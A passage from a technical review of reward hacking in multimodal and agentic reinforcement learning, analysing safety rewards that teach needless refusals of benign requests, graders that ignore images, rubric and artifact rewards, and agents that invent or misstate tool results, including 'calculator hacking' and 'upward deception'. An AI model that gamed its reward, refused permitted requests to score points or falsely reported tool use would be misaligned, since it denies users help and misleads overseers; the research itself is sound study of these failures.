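Here y_RL is the response after reinforcement learning and y_SFT is the response before it. The judge also scored both responses from 0 to 10, which gives an average change in quality and the share of responses that got worse. On clear-cut requests, the results by size were:

| Parameters | Hacking rate, R1 | Hacking rate, R2 | Hacking rate, R3 with keywords | Responses made worse, R2 | Average change in quality, R2 |
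|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% | 40.0% | +0.21 |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% | 35.3% | +0.48 |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 41.7% | +0.01 |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% | 26.4% | +0.22 |

Larger models hacked less, and so did models trained with a reference response. But even the best combination, R2 at 32 billion parameters, made more than a quarter of responses worse. Adding ambiguous requests raised the hacking rate, for example from 42.6% to 48.1% for the smallest model under R1.

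Under R1, average quality fell by 0.98 points at 2 billion parameters and 0.64 at 32 billion. At the larger size, 54.9% of responses got worse, but the judge labelled only 18.3% as hacking, so at least two thirds of the worse responses were bad in some other way. One likely cause is the length penalty. R1 does not score an answer's content and gives a small bonus for exceeding five words, so the highest-scoring reply to a benign request is any six words without a refusal phrase.

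NRFR was higher than the overall hacking rate under both R1 and R2 at 2 and 32 billion parameters. Yao and colleagues take this to confirm that reinforcement learning creates new failures. However, NRFR can count a failure as newly rewarded even if the earlier response also failed. Suppose the starting model refuses a harmless request in 40 words and the trained one refuses it in 10. The reward rises by 0.3, and the refusal counts as newly rewarded even though both models refused. The falls in quality under R1 are better evidence because they come from comparing the two responses directly.

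Yao and colleagues also ran a stress test in which one exact refusal sentence earned 5 points, partial matches earned 1 and everything else lost 1, with extra deductions for long responses. The hacking rate depended on the training algorithm. It was 48 to 53% with GRPO, which scores each response relative to a group of responses to the same prompt, and 67 to 68% with RLOO, which compares each response with the average of the others. With DAPO, a third algorithm, the rate fell from 67.2% at 2 billion parameters to 45.5% at 8 billion. The test shows how strongly each algorithm responds to an absurd reward, but it provides little evidence about missing images.

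One chart-reading run rewarded the model only for format. Reward rose 4.7-fold and accuracy only 1.1-fold, while the judge's quality scores fell. Accuracy gained 0.172 per unit of reward, compared with 0.724 to 0.769 for rewards that used the reference answer. This is a clear example of reward rising without better chart reading, but the result was almost inevitable, because a format reward measures only format, while a reward that includes the right answer has to track accuracy to some extent. The 4.7-fold increase also depends on how rarely the model used the required format at the start.

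### How much of this is blindness?

Much of the failure under R1 comes from its point values. Let p be the probability, as far as the policy can tell, that a request is risky. Refusing rather than answering gains 6 points if the request is risky and costs 3 if it is benign, so refusing pays whenever

$$6p > 3(1-p), \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > \tfrac{1}{3}$$

In the clear-cut training set, 234 of 649 requests (36%) are risky. A policy that ignored both the picture and the request would therefore score better by refusing everything than by answering everything. Refusals also tend to be short, so the length penalty lowers the share of risky requests above which refusing everything scores better. The incentive is cruder for ambiguous requests, because R1 gives a higher reward for refusing them, while the judge counts an unnecessary refusal as hacking.

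Giving R1 the picture would not fix any of this. R1 already has the risk label, which determines whether the policy should refuse, and a policy that could reliably tell risky requests from benign ones would get the highest reward by refusing only the risky ones.

By the same arithmetic, R2's points for the decision favour refusal when p is above about 36%. That threshold is barely different from R1's and still just below the share of risky requests in training, so R2's improvement on clear-cut requests probably comes from the reference response. A refusal shares few words with a helpful answer about the picture, so refusing a benign request under R2 loses most of the 3 points.

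Adding the keyword check for visual evidence to R2 raised the hacking rate at every size, by 2.2 to 3.4 percentage points. Adding the vision-language judge on charts lowered it from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on how reliable the check is, not how much visual information it contains. The keyword check plausibly increased hacking because a policy can earn points by reciting objects. Their instructions to the chart judge include an example of this, a refusal that adds "The image contains knives."

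But the comparison changes the task as well as the checker. Charts had no keyword check and safety training had no vision-language judge, so the difference between the tasks could explain the opposite effects. The effects are also small. The clear-cut safety test has 320 requests, so 2.2 points is about seven responses. The safety result is less likely to be chance because the increase appeared at all four sizes, although each size was tested on the same requests. The chart result is a single drop of 1.5 points on a test set whose size the paper does not give.

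The chart result is also hard to interpret because the same model graded answers in training and judged them in evaluation. An appendix says that the evaluation judges were "called only at evaluation time and never during training", but the description of the chart reward names Qwen3-VL-235B as the grader, and the main text acknowledges that it is the same model. If this model misreads a certain kind of chart, training pushes the policy towards answers that fit the misreading, and the evaluation counts those answers as successes. The drop from 10.0% to 8.5% may reflect better chart reading, closer agreement with one judge, or both. Using a different judge, or having people check a sample of the charts, could separate the two.

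This overlap does not affect the safety results, but they have other limits. The policies and the judge are all Qwen3-VL models, and another Qwen model wrote the reference responses. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one model family and used a model rather than people as the judge. The judge's definition of hacking focuses on needless refusals and generic answers, and none of its five criteria covers whether the visual details in a response are true. The hacking rates in the table therefore mostly measure a policy's decision to answer or refuse, and give little indication of how often it invents visual details.

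### When a reference answer can replace the image

Checking against a reference answer rewards looking at the image only if the policy can't get the answer some other way. The policy in *VisionThink* starts with an image at a quarter of full resolution and can request the original. Yang and colleagues at first deducted 0.1 from correct answers that had used the original, to discourage needless requests. The policy stopped requesting it, because it could sometimes guess correctly from the blurry version, and a lucky guess matched the reference answer as well as a correct reading did. They fixed this by moving the 0.1 penalty to answers given without the original when fewer than a fifth of the correct answers to a question came from the blurry image.

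Models can guess the answers to many training questions without seeing the image. Ye and colleagues tested two models on ordinary questions from ViRL39K, a public training set. Without images, Gemma-3 kept about three quarters of its accuracy on questions with free-form answers, and InternVL3-9B kept about half. This helps explain their finding that training without visual information produces much of the usual gain.

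Training with the real images can even make a model see less accurately. Ye and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on geometry problems in two runs of 400 steps, rewarding it for correct answers in the right format. Its accuracy on a geometry benchmark rose from 17.5% to 43.6% in one run and 45.3% in the other. They also tested whether the model could find a named point and read its position correctly in both of a pair of coordinate plots. The untrained model succeeded on 45.5% of pairs, and the two trained models on 40.7% and 41.3%.

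Ye and colleagues propose changing the questions while still using a grader that cannot see the images. They generated plots of labelled points and asked, for example, for the x-coordinate of the lowest point. They paired each plot with another that had the same question, and in many pairs a moved point changed the answer. Without the image, a 7-billion-parameter model was right only 0.3% of the time. Training on these plots, again with a reward for correctness and format, raised its accuracy from 42.5% to 87.5% on new plots more crowded than any it had trained on. Training on grey rectangles instead of the plots produced almost none of this gain after the same 30 steps. Keeping the plots but adding a caption that gave away the answer cut the gain by nearly two thirds.

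These experiments show that a grader that never receives the image can still train a policy to use it, as long as the reference answer depends on the image and nothing else in the prompt reveals the answer.

The same issue arises in preference training, where the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. *mDPO* (2024) trained a small vision-language model on 10,000 such examples, once with the images and once without. The version trained without images did about as well or slightly better on a hallucination benchmark. *PerPO* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) calls this failure "image-unconditional reward hacking", meaning that the model learns which text people prefer but doesn't use the image.

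One remedy is to score answers by measured error. When the task is to locate an object, the score is the area shared by the predicted and true boxes, divided by the total area they cover. When the task is to transcribe a page, the score is based on the number of edits needed to correct the text. The model produces 20 answers to each prompt and learns from the ranking of all 20. On one object-location test, this raised the accuracy of LLaVA-v1.5-7B from 49.3% to 59.6%, compared with 55.1% for direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of answers. This scoring does not use the image either, but it works because the coordinates of the true box are very hard to guess from the question.

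The evidence that PerPO makes a model rely more on the image is weaker. Zhu and colleagues report that PerPO's advantage over direct preference optimization is larger when the model has the image than when it doesn't. But both methods used the same error scores to select or rank answers, so the comparison tests the value of learning from a full ranking rather than that of the scores. The effect on hallucination was mixed. LLaVA-v1.5-7B's hallucination rate on one benchmark rose from 54% to 57% after PerPO, while the rates of two other models fell by 2 and 4 points.

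### Rubrics written by someone who saw the image

A reference answer covers only the result, so it leaves invented visual detail unchecked. A rubric can also cover some of the steps in the reasoning. *AutoRubric* (2025) has a text-only judge compare the policy's reasoning with a list of checkpoints, and the reward is the fraction of checkpoints satisfied. The judge doesn't need the image because the rubric states what the reasoning should contain. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes a related method, ContextRL, which gives the reward model full reference solutions.

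Written references can help even a judge that is given the image. In an example from Zou and colleagues, a judge preferred a caption that called a black laptop silver. It chose the accurate caption after writing its own description of the image and using that as a reference.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RLR³, a method that deliberately hides the image from the grader. Several frontier models each draft a rubric from the image, the question and the reference answer. RLR³ then merges the drafts and keeps the criteria that most of them share, which leaves about three per question. Some criteria are essential, and a response that clearly fails any of these gets a total reward of zero.

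During training, a text-only model applies the rubric. About 61% of the criteria concern a definite value, such as a number, a name or a box. For these, the model copies the value from the response without access to the correct one, and a program compares the two. For the rest, the model compares the response with a written reference and gives no, half or full credit.

Yu and colleagues hide the image because a judge that can see it may work out the answer and then credit the response with an answer it never gave. They also hide the correct values, because the model might copy them instead of finding what the response said. In one of their examples, the question is which part of a power plant uses coal and water to make steam. The response describes "the main heat exchange vessel" at length but never names the boiler. A text-only judge that had the reference answer gave the response full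 credit. The model that had to copy out a value found nothing to copy, so the program gave the response zero.

To test these choices, they wrote 250 bad responses of each of four kinds and measured how often the grader gave undeserved credit:

| Grader | Ordinary responses, accuracy | No final answer | Off topic | Wrong but plausible | Written to fool the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLR³ | 95.0% | 11.5% | 1.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
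| With the image | 94.9% | 14.1% | 2.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| With the correct values exposed | 94.6% | 15.7% | 1.9% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| Without the program | 95.3% | 15.1% | 1.9% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

Giving the grader the image increased undeserved credit by 0.6 to 2.6 points. The increase was largest for responses with no final answer, where a grader that fills in the answer itself would do the most damage. The increase fits that explanation but is modest, and exposing the correct values did more harm in three of the four categories.

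On 15 visual benchmarks, RLR³ also beat training on reference answers alone. The starting model averaged 73.5. Across three training sets, reference answers alone raised the average to 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4, while RLR³ raised it to 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2. These results support using rubrics, but not hiding the image from the grader, because neither method's grader saw it. Yu and colleagues also used the same benchmarks to pick the best of ten checkpoints for each score, which inflates the results for both methods.

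They acknowledge that a rubric may leave out relevant visual evidence. They also suggest that rubrics help less on visual puzzles, where the rubric writer has only the final answer to work from. They use this to explain a smaller gain on the training set OpenMMR, but by their own figures that gain was the largest of the three, at 1.7 points. The smallest was 0.8 points, on DeepVision, which they describe elsewhere as containing visual puzzles, so the explanation may apply to DeepVision instead.

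A more basic limit of the test of bad responses is that it counts only credit on the rubric's criteria, which the grader is told to use as its sole standard. Suppose the rubric for the sales chart requires the policy to identify the March bar and state that it reaches 40. The response "The March bar, which is dark green with a small arrow above it, reaches 40" meets both criteria, even if the bar is blue and has no arrow. A text-only grader cannot check the colour or the arrow unless its notes mention them. It can ignore such details, as RLR³ does, or penalise everything outside its notes, as the keyword version of R3 does, in which case true descriptions of the bar lose points as well as false ones.

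## Graders that are given the image

A grader that receives the sales chart could detect that the March bar is blue and has no arrow above it. Developers have tried to supply this kind of evidence through captions, checklists, rendered screenshots and the image itself. Most of these methods improve training, but a reward model can receive an image and still base its score almost entirely on the text.

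### Adding captions to a reward model

In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) trained a vision-language model called LLaVA-RLHF on 10,000 human preferences. They told annotators to put accuracy about the image ahead of helpfulness. Their reward model had the same design as the policy, except that it produced a score instead of text, so it also received the image. In early runs, even with the image, it sometimes failed to catch details that the policy had made up.

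The researchers therefore also gave the reward model written facts. For each photograph from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, these were five captions, and for one set of multiple-choice questions, they were explanations of the correct answer. The reward model had these facts both when it learned from the human preferences and when it scored the policy.

Without the added facts, reinforcement learning raised the policy's score on LLaVA-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, from 86.3 to 93.4. Its score on MMHal-Bench, which tests for invented visual details with only 96 questions, stayed at 1.8. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the policy learning to write longer answers rather than more accurate ones. With the facts, the scores were 94.1 and 2.1. But the facts may explain only part of the improvement, because this version also penalised long answers and wrong multiple-choice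 answers. The length penalty could explain some of the gain on MMHal-Bench, where short or evasive answers can do well.

Captions also leave out most of what a photograph shows. In one of the paper's examples, the question is where a photo was taken. The reference answer is an airport in Houston, inferred from a sign reading "Welcome to Houston, Texas". LLaVA-RLHF names George Bush Intercontinental Airport and says the sign gives the airport's name. The paper presents this as a more helpful answer, although nothing in the reference supports the name and Houston has another large airport.

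Later reward models rely on the picture alone. *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* (2025) describes one with 7 billion parameters that produces a single score. On VL-RewardBench, it picked the better answer in 65.8% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. This was the best result for an open model at the time. Because such a model generates no text, it takes little compute to run, but a developer can't tell from its output what it detected in the image.

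### Testing perception before rewarding reasoning

In *Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) sorted a model's mistakes on visual maths problems into perception errors and reasoning errors. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only the final answer, greatly reduced the reasoning errors but left the perception errors almost unchanged.

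Their method, PEARL, adds a test of perception. Before training, GPT-4.1 writes a checklist of simple questions for each problem, with short answers that a program can verify. For the sales chart, these might ask which bar stands for March and which gridline it reaches. During training, the policy answers the whole checklist five times without reasoning aloud. Let P be the average share of correct answers. If P is zero, PEARL skips the main problem. Otherwise, the policy attempts the problem, and PEARL multiplies the resulting training signal by

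$$\min(P,\ 0.5)$$

The policy also earns a separate reward for its checklist answers.

This gate is easy to pass. With four questions and five attempts, one correct answer out of 20 is enough, although the training signal is multiplied by only 0.05. The multiplier reaches its maximum at 10 correct answers, so a policy that misreads half the checklist learns as strongly from the main problem as one that reads everything correctly.

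The grader in PEARL still works from text, since a program compares the policy's answers with GPT-4.1's. It also tests perception separately from reasoning, so a policy could read the March bar correctly on the checklist and then describe a green bar with an arrow in its solution, and the reward would not change.

PEARL nevertheless raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average score across six benchmarks from 40.1 to 47.9, while ordinary reinforcement learning raised it to 44.2. (On one of them, MathVerse, the abstract gives PEARL's lead over ordinary training as 6.6 points, but the results table shows 4.4.) When components were added one at a time, the checklist reward contributed 1.6 of the 3.7 points that PEARL gained over ordinary training. The gate and the multiplier contributed 1.2, and the remaining 0.9 came from removing the drift penalty and changing which examples to keep. With the weight on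 the checklist reward set to zero, the average was only 44.8, so the gate seems to do little without it.

Replacing GPT-4.1's short checklists with longer, more detailed ones based on full descriptions of each image lowered the average to 45.5. PEARL needs a stronger model to write the checklists, and the policy has to generate extra answers at every step, but skipping hopeless problems saves time. Overall, training took less time than with DAPO, the most similar method without a checklist.

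### Rendering code before scoring it

When a policy writes code for a web page or a vector drawing, the picture doesn't exist until someone runs the code. A text-only grader has to judge the code without seeing the result. In render-then-grade training, a browser or drawing program turns the code into an image, and the grader compares that image with a target or the user's request.

A grader that compares the output with the target image can still reward the wrong thing. Suppose the target page is 95% white background and 5% black text, and the reward is the share of matching pixels. A blank white page scores 95%. A page with all the right text, shifted so that none of it overlaps the original, scores only 90%, because the 5% of pixels where the text should be and the 5% where it appears instead are all mismatches. A vision-language judge would tolerate the shift, but it might miss a wrong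 digit in a small table.

A screenshot shows only appearance. A button that does nothing looks the same as one that works, and a page that displays a copy of the target image would match it perfectly. To catch these problems, a grader has to inspect the code or click the button. Rendering also requires running a browser for every output, and the browser must be isolated from the rest of the system because the code comes from a model in training.

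### Reward models that ignore the picture

Reward models learn from pairs of better and worse answers, and the wording alone often shows which answer is better. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained reward models separately on each of three public datasets of such pairs. The models picked the better answer 91.4% of the time on new pairs from the dataset they had trained on, but only 68.1% on pairs from the other two.

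The researchers then removed the images from the test pairs. On familiar data, accuracy fell by only 2.8 points. On one dataset, POVID, it fell from 100% to 98.8%. POVID's bad answers are good answers with false details inserted, and many of these details have little to do with the question. A reward model can learn to reject answers with irrelevant details without checking whether the details are true. Text-only models remained accurate when the better and worse answers had the same average length, so length was not the main clue.

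To find out how much this matters, Li, Wen and colleagues trained a second reward model on the same data without images, then split the unfamiliar pairs by whether this text-only model judged them correctly. The normal reward model, which sees the images, was on average 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs the text-only model got wrong. Some of those pairs may be difficult for any model or have doubtful labels, so text shortcuts may not explain the whole gap. But the gap is large, and those are the pairs where a reward model most needs the image.

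Their remedy trains the two models side by side and gives more weight to pairs that the text-only model finds hard. If L is the normal model's loss on a pair, a measure of how badly it predicts the human choice, and L_text is the text-only model's loss, the weight is

$$\frac{L_{\text{text}}}{L + L_{\text{text}}}$$

If the normal model's loss on a pair is 0.5 and the text-only model's loss is 2, the pair gets a weight of 0.8. If the text-only loss is instead 0.1 because the wording reveals the answer, the weight is about 0.17. This weighting raised accuracy on unfamiliar datasets from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on familiar data fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. The text-only model adds to the compute needed for training, but developers can discard it afterwards.

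The shortcuts also affect how useful a reward model is. The researchers had a vision-language model write 64 answers to each question and used a reward model to choose one. On MM-Vet, a general test, the vision-language model scored 43.4 without selection. Choosing with a standard reward model trained on the RLHF-V dataset lowered the score to 39.9, while choosing with the reweighted version raised it to 44.5.

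Another approach is to build training pairs whose wording reveals less about which answer is right. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) took captions from the web and changed one fact in many of them, such as the color of a fence from red to blue. The two captions match in length and style, so the reward model usually needs the picture to tell which is right. Creating 22,000 pairs took 10 seconds on one processor core. Training leaves the underlying vision-language model unchanged and adjusts only a few thousand numbers that convert its internal state into a score.

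Other ways of making pairs without annotators did badly. When the wrong caption came from a different image, the reward model reached 99% accuracy in training but did worse on a benchmark than the same model before training. When the pairs set human captions against a model's own, accuracy on that benchmark was 36%, well below chance, and the reward model tended to choose captions with more invented objects. Li, Fan and colleagues trace both failures to differences in length and style.

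### Scores on the main benchmarks

Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025), in *Multimodal RewardBench*, collected 5,211 pairs of answers to questions about images, covering areas such as knowledge, reasoning and safety. The best judges at the time, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chose the better answer 72% of the time. The successor, which Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2025) present in *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, adds tasks in which the answers themselves contain images. It has 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks, and each judge sees every pair in both orders. These are the percentages of judgements that matched the human choice:

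| Judge | Creating images | Editing images | Mixed text and images | Visual reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4 | 74.9 | 76.4 | 79.5 | 76.3 |
| GPT-5 | 70.5 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 70.2 | 72.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5 | 71.3 | 75.1 | 66.6 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1 | 67.3 | 70.5 | 56.6 | 64.6 |
| GPT-4o | 60.3 | 65.0 | 61.5 | 51.9 | 59.7 |

Humans score above 90%, but the selection of pairs exaggerates the gap between humans and models. For the first three tasks, Hu and colleagues discarded pairs on which nine AI judges almost all agreed, and then pairs on which the human annotators disagreed, so the remaining pairs are hard for models and easy for people.

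On the reasoning task, judges favored answers that included pictures, a crude shortcut available only to judges that are given the images. Some pairs set a text-only answer against one with pictures, such as sketches made while solving the problem. GPT-5 was right 88.2% of the time when the better answer had pictures and 38.9% when it did not. Gemini 3 Pro had a smaller gap of 17.9 points. A policy training against such a judge could raise its score by adding a sketch, whether or not the sketch helped.

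The two papers report different results on how well benchmark scores predict a grader's usefulness. Hu and colleagues used seven judges to pick the best of eight outputs and found that judges with higher benchmark scores made better choices, with correlations above 0.8 on every task. Li, Fan and colleagues found that benchmark rank did not predict how well their reward models selected answers. Two of them had similar benchmark scores but differed by 6.4 points at spotting invented details. Another, retrained on mistakes the policy had actually made, reduced the rate of invented objects in captions by 5.1 points while scoring lower on every reward benchmark.

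The results are compatible if benchmarks can separate strong judges from weak ones but not judges of similar strength. Hu and colleagues compared general-purpose models of very different ability, whereas the small reward models in the other study differed mainly in their training pairs. A developer choosing between two similar graders would probably learn more from testing them on the mistakes of the policy being trained than from the benchmark.

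A version of the small reward model built on Qwen3-VL-32B averaged 59.9% on the four tasks, about level with GPT-4o. Qwen3-VL-32B itself scored 64.6% when prompted to write out a judgement. The written judgement takes more compute because the model must generate text for both orders of each pair, while the small reward model needs one pass per answer.

### MJ1: observations before scores

A judge that writes a long assessment tends to pay less attention to the image as it goes on, and the score comes last. Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026), in *MJ1*, try to counter this by fixing the order of work. Their judge goes through five stages:

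1. It describes what each image shows.
2. It lists the claims made in each of the two responses.
3. It checks each claim against its own description.
4. It assesses both responses on criteria for the task.
5. It gives each response a score from 1 to 10, with no ties.

For the sales chart, the judge would first note a blue bar at 40, then extract the claim that the bar is dark green, and then mark the two as inconsistent. If it misread the bar at the first stage, the later stages would repeat the mistake.

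These instructions alone raised the accuracy of an untrained model, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, from 62.4% to 66.2% on 500 image-editing examples. The gain on 500 reasoning examples was 1.7 points, or about eight judgements. Kumar and colleagues then trained the model, first on example assessments and then by reinforcement learning. The reward has three parts: up to 0.2 for following the format, 1 for choosing the response that humans preferred, and 1 for consistency.

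For the consistency part of the reward, the training program waits until the judge has completed an assessment, then swaps the two responses and all references to them in the first three stages. It deletes the rest of the assessment and has the judge redo the criteria and scores. The judge earns the point if it still prefers the same response. Before training with this reward, the judge chose the first response about twice as often as the second, and afterwards it chose the two almost equally often.

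This test measures whether the order of the responses affects the verdict, not whether the image does. A judge that always preferred the longer response would pass every time, because swapping the responses doesn't change which one is longer. The researchers acknowledge that a judge could earn the reward without using the images, and note that the training needs examples whose answers can't be determined from the text alone.

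The paper reports one piece of evidence that consistency and image use go together. A separate test on the untrained model replaced the images with blank squares or with images from other examples. Consistency was highest with the right images, lower with blank ones and lowest with the wrong ones. Given the wrong images, the model accurately described the wrong scene, and its descriptions then conflicted with the claims. But training on the consistency reward may teach a model to earn it without using the images, so the same test on the finished judge would be more informative.

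MJ1 scored 77.0% on Multimodal RewardBench 2, compared with 58.5% for the model it started from. That is a large gain for a model that uses only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time. Its lead over Gemini 3 Pro is 0.7 points, about the size of the sampling error on 4,000 pairs. MJ1 takes a lot of compute because each assessment can run to thousands of words, and training generates 32 per example plus a swapped version of each.

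### When the picture is the output

An image generator's grader is always given the image, but the policy can still find faults that the grader does not penalise. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the generator Janus-Pro with several rewards, including HPS, which predicts which images people will like, and a reward from an object detector that checks for the things named in the prompt. Each reward mostly improved its own measure while others fell. HPS led to garish colours, and the detector led to plain scenes with the objects in the middle.

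All the rewards produced structural faults, including warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. The researchers assembled 202 pairs of images, one with such a fault and one without, and tested eight existing reward models on them. The best, ImageReward, had an accuracy of 0.68, counting ties as half, and HPS had 0.53. The object detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs, presumably because a warped racket is still recognisable as a racket.

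They then built ArtifactReward, which uses a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters to check whether an image contains unrealistic faults. The score is the probability the model assigns to the answer "no". Instead of retraining the model, an automatic procedure rewrites the question until the answers best match the labels on about 200 example images. ArtifactReward reached 0.80 on the 202 pairs, though the tuning examples seem to come from the same collection, which would make this figure too favourable.

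Adding ArtifactReward to the other rewards made images more realistic in every set-up. With the 7-billion-parameter generator, training on HPS alone lowered realism on one benchmark from 0.55 to 0.47, and adding ArtifactReward raised it to 0.66. Scores for beauty fell from 0.65 to 0.58. GPT-4o, which did the scoring, matched human choices on only 60.3% of image-creation pairs in Multimodal RewardBench 2, so small differences in its scores mean little. ArtifactReward requires one extra question per image, and it still failed to prefer the clean image in about a fifth of the pairs.

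Some faults are hard to see in a single image. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained the generator FLUX.2-dev with a reward model based on about 5 million human votes. When this was the only reward, the score kept rising while the images stopped improving and then got worse. They added two checklists for each prompt, one for what the image should contain and one for what it should leave out. The second checklist applies only when the prompt calls for strict adherence, because an unrequested flower is not a fault in a loosely described landscape.

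They then examined 205 of the trained model's failures and found that it repeatedly added unrequested garbled writing and drifted towards photographic realism. Garbled writing is visible in a single image, but the drift is harder to judge because one storybook illustration may look somewhat realistic without being wrong. A judge therefore compares each new image with one that the original model made from the same prompt, in both orders, and checks whether the new one looks more like a photograph. The judge skips this check for prompts that ask for realism.

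The result of these checks acts as a veto. Let z be the image's score from the preference model, measured from the average of the batch, and let v be 1 if a check finds a problem and 0 otherwise. The score becomes

$$z - v \max(z, 0)$$

An attractive image with z = 1.5 and garbled writing therefore drops to 0, while a poor image with the same flaw and z = −0.5 stays at −0.5. Passing the checks doesn't raise an image's score. When the researchers instead gave points for passing, the policy had another reward to exploit. Its images beat the original model's in 52.6% of comparisons, compared with 63.5% under the veto.

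The veto did not improve the overall results by itself, since the model trained without these checks won 64.2% of comparisons. But the two models failed on different prompts, and averaging their parameters gave a model that won 66.0%. All these figures come from an AI judge and a single training run per set-up, using the best of five checkpoints from each run. Human votes on Arena, a website where people choose between images without knowing which model made them, provide stronger evidence. The averaged model rated 69 points above the original there, which corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons. However, the preference model was trained on votes from the same site, so this result shows that Arena's voters like the new images more, and other users may want something different.

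The method requires a lot of computation. Each prompt has about 18 questions on what the image should contain, and a 27-billion-parameter model answers the applicable ones for each of the prompt's 24 images. The drift check also needs an image from the original model and two comparisons for every new image. It can detect only changes that someone has already noticed and described, and it cannot detect faults the original model already had, because both images show them.

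## Graders that cannot check tool results

When an agent searches the web or opens a file, it later reports what happened in its answer. A grader that reads only the answer cannot check that report, whereas a grader of generated images at least receives the image.

### From the tool call to the score

Suppose the March sales figure is on a company web page instead of a chart. The policy writes a tool call that names the browser and gives a query or an address. A separate program runs the call and returns the text of the page, including the line "March: 40 units". The policy then answers, "I checked the company's page, and it sold 40 units in March." The training system passes some part of this record to the grader, which returns a score.

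The answer contains one claim about sales and another about what the policy did. This table shows which false answers a grader could catch if it made perfect use of what it read. The true figure is 40 throughout.

| What happened | What the policy reports | Answer only | Answer and reference answer | Answer and tool calls | Answer, calls and results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The page gives 40 | The page gives 60 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
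| The policy never searched | It searched and found 40 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| The search returned an error | It searched and found 40 | No | No | No | Yes |

In the last two rows, the policy guessed the right figure, so a grader with a reference answer gives full reward despite the invented search. The same grader gives no reward for "the search failed", so inventing a result earns more reward on average whenever the policy has some chance of guessing right. The necessity judge in *Spurious Tool Use* reads calls but not results, so it could catch only the case where the search never took place.

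Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, give a formal definition of such reports. Let g be the user's goal, τ the full trajectory and R_f the final report, and let Φ be 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent shows "upward deception" when

$$\Phi(R_f, g) > \Phi(\tau, g)$$

which means that the report looks like a success and the run was a failure. This is the overestimation error of Lang and colleagues with only two possible values. A training grader that reads only R_f computes the left-hand side and rewards it. The definition doesn't mention intent, so it also covers an agent that simply misread a file.

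### The browser as a calculator

OpenAI's GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, sometimes used its browser tool to do arithmetic and then behaved as if it had searched the web. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues call this calculator hacking in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, classes it as reward hacking and reports that it had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour the researchers measured.

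OpenAI has attributed the behaviour to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of the web tool. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) similarly write in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that the model "learned to invoke search superficially". If any browser call earns reward regardless of its content, the model can easily earn that reward by using the browser for a quick sum.

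This case traces back to a faulty reward, but the grader may or may not have had the evidence it needed. It could have been a rule that counted browser calls without reading the queries. It could also have been a judge that read the query "17 × 23" and wrongly credited it as research.

To measure the behaviour, the researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed the last reply and had a newer model write a replacement. GPT-5 Thinking then graded the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. When grading for misalignment, it could also read the newer model's reasoning. The researchers later ran the same graders on real traffic from the newer model to compare their forecasts with the outcomes. In a retrospective test, an automated audit of the simulated replies would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. Williams and colleagues treat this as limited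 evidence because it involves only one, fairly common behaviour.

The behaviour appeared at a similar rate when GPT-5.1 replied to conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Those chats predate GPT-5.1, so the behaviour probably came from the model rather than from its own users' requests.

The behaviour persisted in later models, appearing in 11.0 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.2 and 35.2 from GPT-5.4, or about one in 2,800. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) includes a pre-release estimate for it under the name "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". From all its estimates together, OpenAI concluded that very significant increases in misaligned behaviour were unlikely. A tripling from such a low base may not count as very significant, but the forecast was still poor. A revised estimate, which the researchers finalised after release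 but before looking at the outcome, was 1.7 per 100,000, or 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues mainly blame differences between the simulated and real environments. Those differences are a serious weakness for this kind of behaviour, because what a model does with a tool depends on how the tool responds.

### False reports in everyday use

The same study has a category for replies that misstate a tool's output or invent results. GPT-5.2 gave 65.0 such replies per 100,000 and GPT-5.4 gave 206.8, or about one in 480. Changes in what users asked for probably don't explain the increase, because when GPT-5.4 answered conversations taken from GPT-5.2's deployment, the graders flagged 198.2 per 100,000, close to the rate they later found in real use. GPT-5.4 therefore seems to misreport tool results more often, but these figures don't show which part of its training was responsible.

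A broader measure of deception had fallen one release earlier. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that in traffic tests before release, GPT-5.1 was deceptive 7.7% of the time and GPT-5.2 1.6%. This measure combines false statements about which tools the model ran or what they returned with invented citations, overconfidence and several other faults. A developer that watches only the total could easily miss a rise in false tool reports.

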